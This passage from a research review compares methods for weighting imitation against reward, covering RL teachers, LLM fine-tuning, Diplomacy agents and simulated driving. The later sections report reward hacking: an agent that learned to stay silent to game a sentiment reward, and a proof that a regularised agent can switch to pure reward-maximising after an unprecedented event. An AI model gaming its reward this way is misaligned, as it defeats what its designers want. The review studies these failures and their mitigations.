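where α sets how quickly the weight falls as the auxiliary policy's predictions get worse.

If the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, w(s) is the auxiliary policy's probability of that action raised to the power α. Suppose α is 4. When the learner chooses between four doors, the auxiliary policy gives the teacher's door a probability of 1/3, so w is about 0.01. If the auxiliary policy predicts the next digit of the code with probability 0.95, w is about 0.81. Unlike Price and Boutilier's confidence test, this calculation does not require any value estimates.

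Weihs and colleagues compared ADVISOR with other methods on 13 tasks, including these:

| | Reward only | Imitation only | Fixed mix or one after the other | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors, average reward | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1.00 |
| Grid with lava, average reward | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Same grid, teacher acts randomly near the goal | 0 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 3D navigation to a given point, success rate | 79.0% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
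| 3D search for an object, success rate | 31.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

(In the first three rows, each figure is the expected result of the best of ten random hyperparameter settings.)

In the Poisoned Doors, the reward-only learner presumably avoided the unlocked doors but never found the code. ADVISOR presumably got the code from the teacher, which can supply the next digit when asked for advice at the locked door. The 3D tasks are better evidence of the method's usefulness, because Weihs and colleagues designed some of the smaller tasks to expose the imitation gap. In the object search, ADVISOR's success rate was twice that of reward-only training after a tenth of the training steps, but slightly lower at the end.

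ADVISOR measures whether the learner can copy the teacher, not whether it should. It gives less weight to a teacher that acts randomly near the goal, because those actions are unpredictable, but the learner will go on imitating a teacher that makes the same mistake every time, because that mistake is easy to predict.

### Does the teacher improve results?

ADVISOR can fail even when the teacher makes no mistakes. Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023) show this in *TGRL* with a maze called Tiger Door. The path forks near the end, with a goal on one side and a trap on the other, and the two swap places at random between episodes. The teacher can see which side the goal is on and walks straight to it. The learner cannot see this, but it can touch a button elsewhere in the maze to find out.

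The learner can predict every step the teacher takes before the fork, so ADVISOR makes it imitate those steps. By the time the teacher becomes unpredictable, the learner has missed its chance to go to the button. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, an adapted version of ADVISOR did about as well in this maze as pure imitation, which reaches the goal half the time.

Teacher-guided reinforcement learning (TGRL) sets the weight on imitation by comparing two policies. The main policy learns from both reward and the teacher, while the second learns from reward alone. The teacher's influence grows when the main policy earns more reward than the second and shrinks when it earns less.

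The main policy maximises its reward minus λ times its cross-entropy with the teacher, much like the reward-minus-λ·KL objective in the first section. The imitation weight λ changes as follows:

λ = λ_max / (1 + ν), with ν ← ν − η · [J(π) − J(π_R)].

J(π) is the main policy's expected total reward, J(π_R) is the second policy's, η is a step size, and ν never goes below zero. Suppose η is 0.05 and λ_max and ν are both 1, so λ is 0.5. If the main policy earns 10 points more than the second, ν falls to 0.5 and λ rises to 0.67; if it earns 10 points less, ν rises to 1.5 and λ falls to 0.4. Shenfeld and colleagues rescale the reward difference so that one step size works for every task.

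In the hardest test of TGRL, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen to a target position using only touch. The teacher, which knew the pen's exact position, succeeded 78% of the time. Reward-only training reached 47%, pure imitation 54% and TGRL 73%. TGRL started with a high imitation weight that fell during training, and it did better than versions with a fixed weight.

TGRL also worked with teachers that were bad at the task. In Tiger Door, it always reached the goal, even when its teacher succeeded only 40% of the time. In a grid with lava, where an agent trained on reward alone never succeeded, TGRL's success rate was 97% with a teacher that succeeded 80% of the time and 65% with one that succeeded 40% of the time.

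A competing method, COSIL, adjusts the weight to keep the learner at a set distance from the teacher. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the best of eight distances for each task, COSIL matched TGRL on three of four tasks, but its average over all eight distances was much lower. That average matters because a designer seldom knows in advance how closely a good policy should resemble the teacher's.

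A drawback of TGRL's comparison is that the reward-only policy collects half of the experience. The comparison is also uninformative if that policy learns nothing, since even a poor teacher then seems useful. To make this less likely, Shenfeld and colleagues let both policies learn from the same pool of experience, so the reward-only policy can learn from the main policy's successes.

Another weakness of TGRL is that it uses a single λ for the whole task, so it cannot follow the teacher closely in one part of the task and ignore it in another. It may also get stuck if the learner has to move far from the teacher's policy before its reward improves.

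### Making the teacher easier to copy

Designers can try to close the imitation gap instead of lowering the imitation weight. Weihs and colleagues mention work by Warrington and others that trains the teacher and learner together, so that the teacher adapts to the learner. In Tiger Door, an adapted teacher would touch the button before going to the goal, even though it does not need to.

Such a teacher does worse at the task itself. Suppose the reward is 1 for the goal and −1 for the trap, and the detour to the button subtracts 0.2. A teacher that goes straight to the goal earns 1, but its imitator earns 0 on average. A teacher that takes the detour earns 0.8, and its imitator can earn the same.

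This approach also requires a teacher the designer can retrain. Weihs and colleagues could not use it because their teachers were fixed, and neither can anyone who has only recordings of human behaviour.

Designers can also give the learner more information or a better memory. Shenfeld and colleagues note that remembering past observations is sometimes enough to make up for not knowing what the teacher knows. It is not enough in Tiger Door, because nothing the learner sees on the teacher's route shows where the goal is.

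### Imitation and reward in language models

Developers of language models face the same choice. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token counts as an action. Developers commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. They then train it on reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

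Training by imitation and training on reward both have drawbacks. *AMFT* (He, Feng and Li, 2025) reports a visual navigation task in which a model trained only by imitation succeeded 88% of the time under familiar rules but only 2.5% of the time when the rules changed. A model trained only on reward succeeded 85% of the time under familiar rules and 45% when they changed. But a model trained only on reward has nothing to learn from if it never finds a correct answer.

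He and colleagues' method, AMFT, minimises

(1 − w) · L_RL + w · L_SFT,

where L_RL is the reward-based loss, L_SFT is the imitation loss, and w adjusts during training. From time to time, the method estimates how a slightly higher w would affect the model's reward on a separate set of validation questions. For a training step of size α, the estimate is

α · [g · (−∇L_SFT) − g · (−∇L_RL)],

where g is the gradient of the validation reward and −∇L is the direction in which a training step on loss L moves the model. The first product measures how much an imitation step would raise the validation reward, and the second does the same for a reward step. If the first is larger, w goes up. He and colleagues describe this as optimising long-term performance, but the estimate looks only one training step ahead.

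A second adjustment depends on the entropy of the model's output. He et al. write that imitation should increase when the output becomes too random and decrease when it becomes too predictable. Their published update formula does the opposite, so it is unclear which version they used to produce their results.

Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMFT averaged 61.3% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 54.6% for supervised fine-tuning followed by reward training. With only the entropy adjustment, it scored 57.0%. With only the weight estimate learned from validation reward, it scored 55.0%, hardly better than the usual two stages. The method also takes extra computing time and depends on good validation questions.

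### Imitating only after failure

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule called Hybrid Post-Training (HPT). The model writes eight answers to each question. In tests, Qwen models imitated a supplied solution if all eight answers were wrong and learned from reward otherwise. A weaker Llama model imitated the solution if two or fewer answers were correct.

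The rule uses imitation where rewards give the model nothing to learn from. The reward-based method compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight, so if all of them fail, every difference is zero. Even a model that answers a question correctly one time in ten will, by chance, fail all eight attempts 43% of the time.

HPT averaged 52.7% on six maths benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Imitation followed by reward training scored 46.5%, and LUFFY, which uses a fixed proportion of demonstrations, scored 49.8%. With the Llama model, HPT reached 18.2%, compared with 13.2% for LUFFY and 9.6% for training on reward alone.

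It is hard to tell whether HPT or AMFT is better, although both groups started from the same Qwen model. AMFT's closest competitor was SRFT, which sets the imitation weight by entropy and trailed AMFT by only 1.8 points on average. He and colleagues copied SRFT's published score of 35.3% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Lv and colleagues wrote their own version of SRFT because the official code was not public, and it scored 18.4%.

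HPT can favour imitation where ADVISOR would favour reward. It uses imitation when the learner fails, but the learner may be failing because the teacher acts on information the learner cannot see. In Poisoned Doors, a learner that has not found the code fails every time it tries the lock, and HPT would then train it to imitate the teacher's choice of an unlocked door. This is less of a problem in maths, where the question usually contains all the information needed to solve it.

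### Using the teacher only on successful attempts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on someone else's solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates its own answers and the teacher model scores each token. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely otherwise.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, found that simply adding this to reward training did not help. They trained two students with the same teacher, one from the teacher's model family and one from another, and averaged their scores on ten maths benchmarks:

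| | Larger student, same family | Smaller student, different family |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.3% | 31.7% |
| Distillation only | 56.0% | 35.3% |
| Reward only | 57.4% | 36.9% |
| Distillation and reward added together | 56.4% | 36.5% |
| Distilled RL | 59.0% | 40.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that distillation quickly brings the student close to the teacher and then holds it there, which leaves little room for reward to improve the student further.

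Their own method, Distilled RL, has no separate imitation loss. Reward determines whether an attempt is reinforced, and the teacher affects how much credit each token gets. For each token in a successful attempt, the method divides the teacher's probability by the student's and limits extreme ratios. It then divides the ratios by their geometric mean. If an answer has three tokens with ratios of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the geometric mean is 0.5 and the final weights are 2, 1 and 0.5. The teacher therefore shifts credit between tokens without changing the overall strength of the update.

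In an unsuccessful attempt, every token has a weight of 1, so the teacher has no influence. Training lowers the probability of the tokens in such an attempt, so giving more weight to the tokens the teacher prefers would push the student hardest away from them. When Wang and colleagues applied the teacher's weights to unsuccessful attempts as well, the larger student's score fell by 8.8 points and the smaller one's by 6.4.

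If every attempt at a question fails, the method gives the student nothing to learn from, through either the reward or the teacher. Even so, the share of such questions fell faster than with distillation or reward alone, which suggests that what the student learned from its successes helped it with other questions.

Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, concluded instead that an attempt's success or failure has little effect on distillation. They reached this conclusion after an experiment that reversed the usual practice of reinforcing correct answers and discouraging wrong ones. They also simplified distillation to a reward of +1 for each token to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and −1 for each token to which it assigns a lower one. This worked about as well as the standard method.

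Another of their experiments suggests how to reconcile the two findings. They trained a student only on tokens that the teacher considered at least 2.2 times as likely as the student did. These made up less than 1.5% of all tokens, yet the student scored 64.5%, compared with 64.1% for full distillation. When they also reinforced the tokens the teacher considered much less likely and those on which the two roughly agreed, the score fell to 40.3%, below the student's starting score of 42.0%.

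Pushing a student away from the teacher where they strongly disagree is therefore very harmful, and Distilled RL does this when it also applies the teacher's weights to failures. Wang and colleagues' test shows that learning the opposite of good advice is harmful, but it does not establish whether a teacher's advice on failed attempts is useful. The teacher was also clearly better than the student in both papers' main experiments. Checking for success ought to matter more when the teacher is often wrong.

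The five methods differ most when the teacher is reliably wrong or the learner never succeeds by itself. The last two columns follow from how each method works and are not test results:

| | What it has to measure | Teacher makes the same mistake every time | Learner never succeeds by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVISOR | How well the learner can predict the teacher | Keeps imitating | Imitates wherever the teacher is predictable |
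| TGRL | Reward with and without the teacher | Imitates less once reward-only training does better | Keeps imitating, with little to compare against |
| AMFT | Reward on validation questions, and entropy | Imitates less if the validation reward reveals the harm | Relies on entropy if the validation reward stays at zero |
| HPT | Success rate on each question | Imitates the mistake wherever the learner fails | Imitates |
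| Distilled RL | Success of each attempt | Gives too much credit to the wrong parts of successful attempts | Learns nothing |

### Several teachers at once

Developers sometimes train separate expert models for different subjects and then distil them into one student. Each expert might be good in its own subject but mislead the student in others. In *Open-MOPD* (August 2026), Gao, Chi and colleagues tested whether such conflicts between teachers explain why the student usually falls short of them.

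Researchers trained three experts, one each in maths, coding and following instructions. A label on each question determined which expert taught the student. A single student taught by all three experts averaged 28.1%, compared with 31.6% for separate students each taught by one expert.

Gao and colleagues looked for conflicts by having all three experts assign a probability to every token the student wrote. The highest of the three probabilities was more than 2.7 times the lowest for only 0.62% of tokens. Removing the most disputed 1%, 5% and 20% of tokens from training lowered the score by 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75 points, respectively. Using the average of the three experts wherever they roughly agreed lowered it by 0.83 points.

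The main problem was that answers were much longer in some subjects than in others. Answers in maths and coding averaged about 10,500 tokens, compared with 409 for following instructions. Every token counted equally in training, and the student fell furthest behind in following instructions, which made up 20% of the questions but only 1% of the tokens. Gao and colleagues gave each subject an equal share of the training loss, then shifted weight towards the subjects in which the student was still furthest from its teacher. With these changes and more frequent updates of the student's own probabilities, the score rose to 31.2%.

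The finding that experts rarely disagree may not apply widely. All three experts and the student started from the same model, so they were likely to agree on most tokens. Gao and colleagues also report the full result for only one student.

Lin and colleagues found in September 2026 that taking disagreement into account did help. Their student had a maths teacher and a coding teacher, and both evaluated every token. When the two disagreed, the student followed the teacher for the subject at hand, unless the other strongly disagreed, in which case it skipped the token. Compared with using only the teacher for each subject, this raised the score on a coding benchmark from 27.9% to 32.9% and on AIME 2024 from 60.0% to 61.3%. A stricter version that skipped every token they disagreed on ignored more than 90% of tokens and gained almost nothing.

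The two groups measured disagreement differently, which may explain their different results. Suppose the student gives a token in a maths answer a probability of 0.3, the maths teacher 0.9 and the coding teacher 0.25. The teachers' probabilities are far apart, so Gao and colleagues' filter would remove the token, although the student could learn from the maths teacher here. Lin and colleagues' rule would keep the token because the coding teacher's probability is close to the student's, but would skip it if the coding teacher's probability were 0.1.

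### A different teacher for each token

In *Compatibility Matters*, Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026) choose a teacher for every token without relying on subject labels. They compare favouring the teacher most confident about the next token, a method from earlier work, with favouring the teacher whose predictions or internal features are closest to the student's.

In a simplified mathematical model, they show that the size of the student's first step towards a teacher depends roughly on

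(similarity of their internal features) × (strength of the teacher's preferences).

Of two teachers, the student learns faster from the one that is more confident or more similar to it, provided they are equal in the other respect.

Wei and colleagues tested this with two teachers at a time. In one task, the student had to solve a maths problem and write a kernel, a small program for a graphics chip, in the same answer. In another, it only had to write a kernel. These are its success rates on a single attempt:

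| | Maths and kernel | Kernel only |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.8% | 9.6% |
| Better of the two teachers alone | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| Teacher assigned by section of the answer | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| More confident teacher | 2.4% | 22.4% |
| More similar teacher | 4.4% | 14.3% |

Choosing by similarity worked best in the first task and choosing by confidence in the second. On ordinary coding problems, neither made much difference.

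Wei and colleagues explain that similarity was informative in the first task because the teachers were essentially retrained versions of the student's starting model, while those in the second task came from other model families. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kernel-writing model was a teacher in both tasks. A developer who had to choose between the two rules in advance would have little basis for the choice.

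Neither rule checks whether the teacher is right. A confident teacher can be wrong, and the teacher most similar to the student may have the least to teach it. Wei and colleagues suggest looking for rules that also take reward into account.

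## When should an agent stay close to human behaviour even at some cost in reward?

So far, this report has mostly treated imitation as a way for a learner to earn more reward sooner. An agent that works with people has another reason to imitate them, because people act on what they expect it to do. When two cars meet on a narrow road, they can pass safely if both drivers keep left or both keep right. An agent that keeps left where people keep right is dangerous, even if it drives skilfully.

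### Why self-play can fail with people

Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent's opponents and partners are copies of itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, self-play produces a policy that no opponent can exploit if it fully converges. This guarantee does not hold when players have to coordinate, because there may be several equilibria, and policies that work well together in one equilibrium can fail with partners who follow another.

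In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten agents to reach their goals on a grid of roads. Different training runs settled on different sides of the road. Agents earned high rewards with partners from their own run and lower rewards with partners from a run that had settled on the other side.

Their remedy adds an imitation term to the usual reward objective:

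reward + λ · Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over a small sample of states and actions observed in the group that the agent will join. The sample was too small for an agent to learn a good policy by imitation alone, but it greatly raised the chance that self-play would find the group's convention. In a game that required agents to take a joint risk, the method also found a convention that self-play alone seldom reached.

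The method assumes that the group already has a stable convention. A fixed weight on imitation, λ, can also create equilibria that the original game did not have. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally they settle on all A or all B. If imitation forces one agent always to choose A, the other four can still settle on B, and the group stays split. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest lowering λ towards zero during training to prevent this, although a fixed λ caused no problems in their tests.

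### Diplomacy without human data

The same problem is much harder in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. Players usually have to cooperate to make progress, for example by using one player's unit to support another's attack. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so two allies who want to attack the same province will fail if each orders a unit to support the other's attack. In the "no-press" version, which most of the research uses, players cannot talk, so they have to rely on shared expectations.

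*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 87% of the points over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, agents of equal strength would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent based on human games, averaged only 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs averaged 1.1%. DORA played well with copies of itself but poorly with other agents, including a second DORA trained separately. Each DORA scored between 3% and 8% among six copies of the other.

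Starting from human play helped. The researchers trained another agent with much the same method, but they started with networks trained on human games and used the human-trained network to propose candidate moves in training games. This agent scored an average of 36.3% against six SearchBots, but only 3.2% against six DORAs.

### Search with a penalty for unusual play

Jacob and colleagues kept the human-trained network as an anchor policy during play. Their method, piKL, uses the objective from the first section, reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the anchor. In Diplomacy, the value of an action depends on what six other players do at the same time, so the program has to compute all the players' policies together.

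On each turn, it takes up to 30 likely actions for every player from the anchor policy and simulates many rounds of choices among them. In each round, a player chooses action a with probability proportional to

exp( [Q(a) + λ · log τ(a)] / (κ + λ) ).

Here τ is the anchor policy, and Q(a) is the average value of a against the other players' choices in earlier rounds. As κ shrinks towards zero over the rounds, the formula approaches the earlier one, τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). The program applies the penalty to every player, so λ affects its predictions of the other players' moves as well as its own move.

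Jacob and colleagues tested how often the program's most likely order for a unit matched the order a person had given, using 226 human games that the networks had not trained on. To measure strength, they had each version play 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy:

- At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people about as well as the imitation policy did, and its score was 1.4 times as high.
- At λ = 0.001, it did better than search without a penalty on both measures, by about 5% in score and 6% in predicting people.

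Staying close to human play therefore did not reduce the score at λ = 0.001, probably because the penalty improved the program's predictions of its human-like opponents. The advantage was less clear in games with a mixed pool of eight agents, where piKL averaged 32.9% and a similar search without a penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The imitation policy averaged only 7.9% in that pool. None of these games included a human player.

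Penalised search can predict people's moves better than imitation alone. In chess, it correctly predicted 54.3% of moves by players rated about 1900, compared with 53.2% for imitation alone. In Go, it predicted 58.5% of professionals' moves, compared with 57.8%. With suitable settings, it also won more than 85% of its games against the imitation model. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan ahead in ways that a network trained to copy their moves does not fully capture. An agent that only imitates may therefore be less human-like than one that also plans ahead.

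### Different weights for different players

The program in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) draws each player's λ from a probability distribution in every simulated round, rather than using a single λ that treats all players as equally predictable. A higher λ makes a player follow common human habits more closely and look less hard for the best move.

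Using a distribution over λ instead of a single value matters most for large mistakes. Suppose two actions are equally common in human games, and one is worse by 0.05 points. If λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the program predicts the worse action 9.6% of the time. A single λ of 0.022 gives the same figure. But if the gap is 0.2 points, the single λ predicts the mistake about once in 8,000 turns, while the distribution predicts it about once in 34. With the distribution, the program can allow for the occasional player who makes bad mistakes without treating every player that way.

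The agent built by Bakhtin and colleagues also uses a different λ for its own play than the values it assumes for other players. It assumes that their values range from 0.0001 to 0.1, but usually chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001. If it played with a high λ, it would copy people's mistakes. If it assumed a low λ for everyone else, it would expect partners to find moves that people seldom find. On the first turn, it plays with λ = 0.01 so that its openings are varied and look more like human ones.

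An agent could go further and assume that everyone else follows the imitation policy exactly. Bakhtin and colleagues built such an agent, BRBot, for comparison. But the imitation policy blunders more than people do, so BRBot can learn to count on mistakes that human opponents will not make.

The new agents, named Diplodocus, also learned by self-play with the penalty in place throughout. Agents that started from a human-trained network but then trained without a penalty gradually moved away from human play.

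### The human tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. All players were anonymous, and although the people knew that one of their opponents was a program, they did not know which. Each agent played 50 games. These are the results among the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five:

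| | Average score | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Best-ranked human | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

(Elo ratings also take into account the strength of a player's opponents and which country the player was given. The margins are one standard error. "High" and "Low" refer to the λ values used in training.)

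The margins of error are too wide to conclude that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, or even BRBot, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. In a separate test against a pool of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 29% and 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA, with standard errors of only one point.

Three expert players also judged the agents from records of the tournament games, without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all three named one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

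### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving also combines individual goals with shared conventions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play, using a reward of +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They added a penalty (λ = 0.075) for departing from an anchor policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving. The self-play amounted to about 63 years of driving.

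The tests used 10,000 recorded traffic scenes that the agents had not been trained on. Each agent controlled one car, and all other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| | Self-play only | With the human anchor |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal without a collision or leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Average time to finish | 3.8 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

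The anchored agent caused a third as many collisions but left the road more often, so its overall success rate was almost the same. Its collisions were also less severe. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Anchored agents also kept a greater distance from other cars, gave way at junctions and avoided cutting in.

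The drawback was slower driving. Training discounted rewards by 1% for every tenth of a second, so reaching the goal after 3.8 seconds was worth 0.68 and reaching it after 6.4 seconds only 0.53. By the agent's own reward, human-like driving gave up more than a fifth of the value of a successful trip. But this penalty for slowness came from the discount, and most passengers would not mind the delay that much.

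On its own, the anchor completed only 37% of the scenes without a collision or leaving the road, but it was good enough to steer self-play towards human conventions. More data brought little further improvement. At-fault collisions fell to 0.6% with three hours of human driving and were at 0.8% with 30 hours. A leading imitation model trained on 52 days of driving scored higher on a standard measure of realism (0.755, compared with 0.725 for the anchored agent and 0.680 for self-play alone), but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

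The test is limited because recorded drivers cannot react. A real driver might brake or swerve into another lane when a car cuts in. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore also used simulated traffic that follows simple rules for keeping its distance. In the 200 scenes with the most interaction, the anchor reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% with recorded traffic, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% with reactive traffic. They did not test the agents with live drivers.

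*SPACeR* (2025) similarly anchors the agent to a pretrained model of human driving and gives it extra reward for actions to which the model assigns high probability. Cornelisse and colleagues report that this model was trained on 500,000 recorded scenes, while their own 30 minutes of data came from 200.

### Close to the imitator but far from the person

All these systems keep the agent close to a model of human behaviour, not to human behaviour itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to such a model and still do things no person would, especially in unfamiliar situations. They are concerned with agents whose reward only approximates what the designers want. For such an agent, a near-perfect reward may be a sign that something has gone wrong, and the penalty is meant to prevent this.

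An agent penalised for departing from an imitator of a person can still do things the person would never do. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator, in an unfamiliar situation, gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The imitator still counts as an excellent copy, because KL(person‖imitator) is only 0.001. An agent that also takes the action one time in 1,000 matches the imitator exactly and incurs no penalty, but KL(agent‖person) is infinite because the person never takes that action.

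A good imitator cannot avoid leaving such openings, because in a new situation it lacks the information to rule out everything the person would never do. An agent trained on reward can search the behaviours that have not been ruled out for one that earns high reward. If the imitator gives a whole pattern of behaviour a probability of one in 22,000, an agent can adopt that pattern with certainty, and the total KL divergence will be about 10. Most of this divergence comes at the start, because once the pattern is under way, the imitator also gives a high probability to its continuing.

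Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any hypothesis about how the person behaves, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the person will maximise the agent's reward. If describing the event and the reward adds 20 bits to the program, the second hypothesis starts with at least about a millionth of the first's weight. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict it equally well. Once the event occurs, the agent can switch to maximising reward with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits, or about 14 in natural logarithms.

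More training data makes simple, unprecedented events harder to find but does not lower the twin's share. The proof shows that such events become harder to find extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

### A teacher that says nothing

To test for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Its reward was high when the student's replies sounded positive. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the anchor for the teacher. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation because they could not find a penalty that worked. A weak penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one prevented any learning.

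With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated each empty reply as neutral, so the agent reliably earned a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget. With a budget of 10, the agent also tended towards silence but could not stay silent as consistently. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the budget-20 agent 89% of the time and over the budget-10 agent 85% of the time.

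A divergence budget of 10 should exclude anything much rarer than one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, so the agent probably differed more from people than from the model of them. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a small average divergence per word can hide a complete change in behaviour.

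The experiment supports part of the argument. It shows an agent steering an imitation model towards a simple pattern unlike human behaviour with little penalty, though the result was unhelpful rather than dangerous. It does not show that high-reward behaviour is generally simple, and the proof concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run.

The objection also has less force in Diplomacy, where the reward is the game score and a high score is what the designers want. It has more force in driving, because a reward for arriving without a crash leaves out much of what makes driving acceptable. The order of the KL divergence also matters. Cohen and colleagues use KL(agent‖anchor), which rules out anything the anchor never does, but Cornelisse and colleagues use KL(anchor‖agent), which does not. If, one time in ten, their agent took an action that the anchor never takes, and it otherwise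 matched the anchor, the divergence would be only 0.11.

### Possible remedies

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The resulting probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so the proposal remains untested.

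In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that such a rule stops being useful when people want an AI system to do something they could not do themselves. Another argued that people can judge results even when the behaviour behind them is unfamiliar, and would welcome a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never have taken. A third suggested measuring closeness at several scales, since a summary of a silent lesson would look strange even if each moment of silence looked likely. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

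*Correlated Proxies* (2024) changes what the penalty measures. It compares the situations that two policies lead to, rather than their probabilities for each action. In its experiments, this led to better results by the designers' true standard in every environment, while a penalty on action probabilities was hard to tune in some of them. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains, the method also comes with a rule for the weight:

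λ = σ · √(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the agent's reward and r is its correlation with the true goal under the anchor policy. The weight is 0.44σ if the correlation is 0.9 and 0.87σ if it is 0.5, so a less trustworthy reward calls for more imitation. In practice, a designer has to estimate r, because the true goal is not available as a number.

Sometimes no weight λ on the distance penalty makes the agent choose the policy its designers want. Suppose a safe anchor policy earns 0, the wanted policy earns 1 at a distance of 2 from the anchor, and a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward earns 5 at a distance of 4. The agent prefers the wanted policy to the anchor only if λ is below 0.5, and prefers it to the exploit only if λ is above 2. If the exploit were at a distance of 20, the agent would choose the wanted policy for any λ between 0.22 and 0.5.

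*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) checked how often a suitable weight existed in four small grid worlds, using distances based on the situations that policies lead to. In one world, none of the ten training runs had a suitable weight. In the other three, the share of runs with one ranged from 0% to 60%, 0% to 30% and 40% to 100%, depending on how the researchers measured distance and how the agent chose its actions. The anchor was the safe policy itself, so imperfect imitation of that policy did not cause the failures.

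## How well do language-model agents choose when and whom to copy?

Developers can set an imitation weight while training an agent, but a finished language model working alongside others has no such setting. It reads what its peers have done and decides, as it writes its response, whether to follow them. In most of the experiments below, which date from 2026, models did this poorly. They often copied good choices, but they also stopped searching too soon and deferred to peers who were wrong.

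### One budget for watching and acting

Jha and colleagues tested language models over 100 rounds of the 25-armed bandit from the first section. The arms' average payoffs were drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the best of the 25 arms has an expected payoff of about 3.8. In each round, an agent could check one peer's latest result before pulling an arm.

The design follows the 2010 tournament with two changes. Every pull both earned a reward and provided information, and watching a peer used tokens instead of a turn. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round for all its reasoning. Unused tokens expired, and an agent that ran out before choosing an arm earned nothing.

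Jha and colleagues contrast these self-interested agents with teams that share a goal, such as the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI coordinated to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

It would be misleading to compare agents that can watch peers with agents that cannot if one group spends more than the other. Dividing reward by tokens does not solve this. Jha and colleagues give the example of a student who scores 80% after five hours of study and 82% after ten. A second student learns from a friend, scores 80% after five hours and stops. The second student has more to show per hour, but the first had also reached 80% after five hours. The researchers therefore compare populations at equal cost:

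ΔJ(C) = J_social(C) − J_solo(C),

where J(C) is the average reward per round that a population is earning once its agents have together used C tokens. Both populations have the same number of agents, so both can search in parallel. Every token counts, including those that went into a discovery that others later copied. If ΔJ(C) is positive, the agents achieve more by watching one another than they would separately for the same cost.

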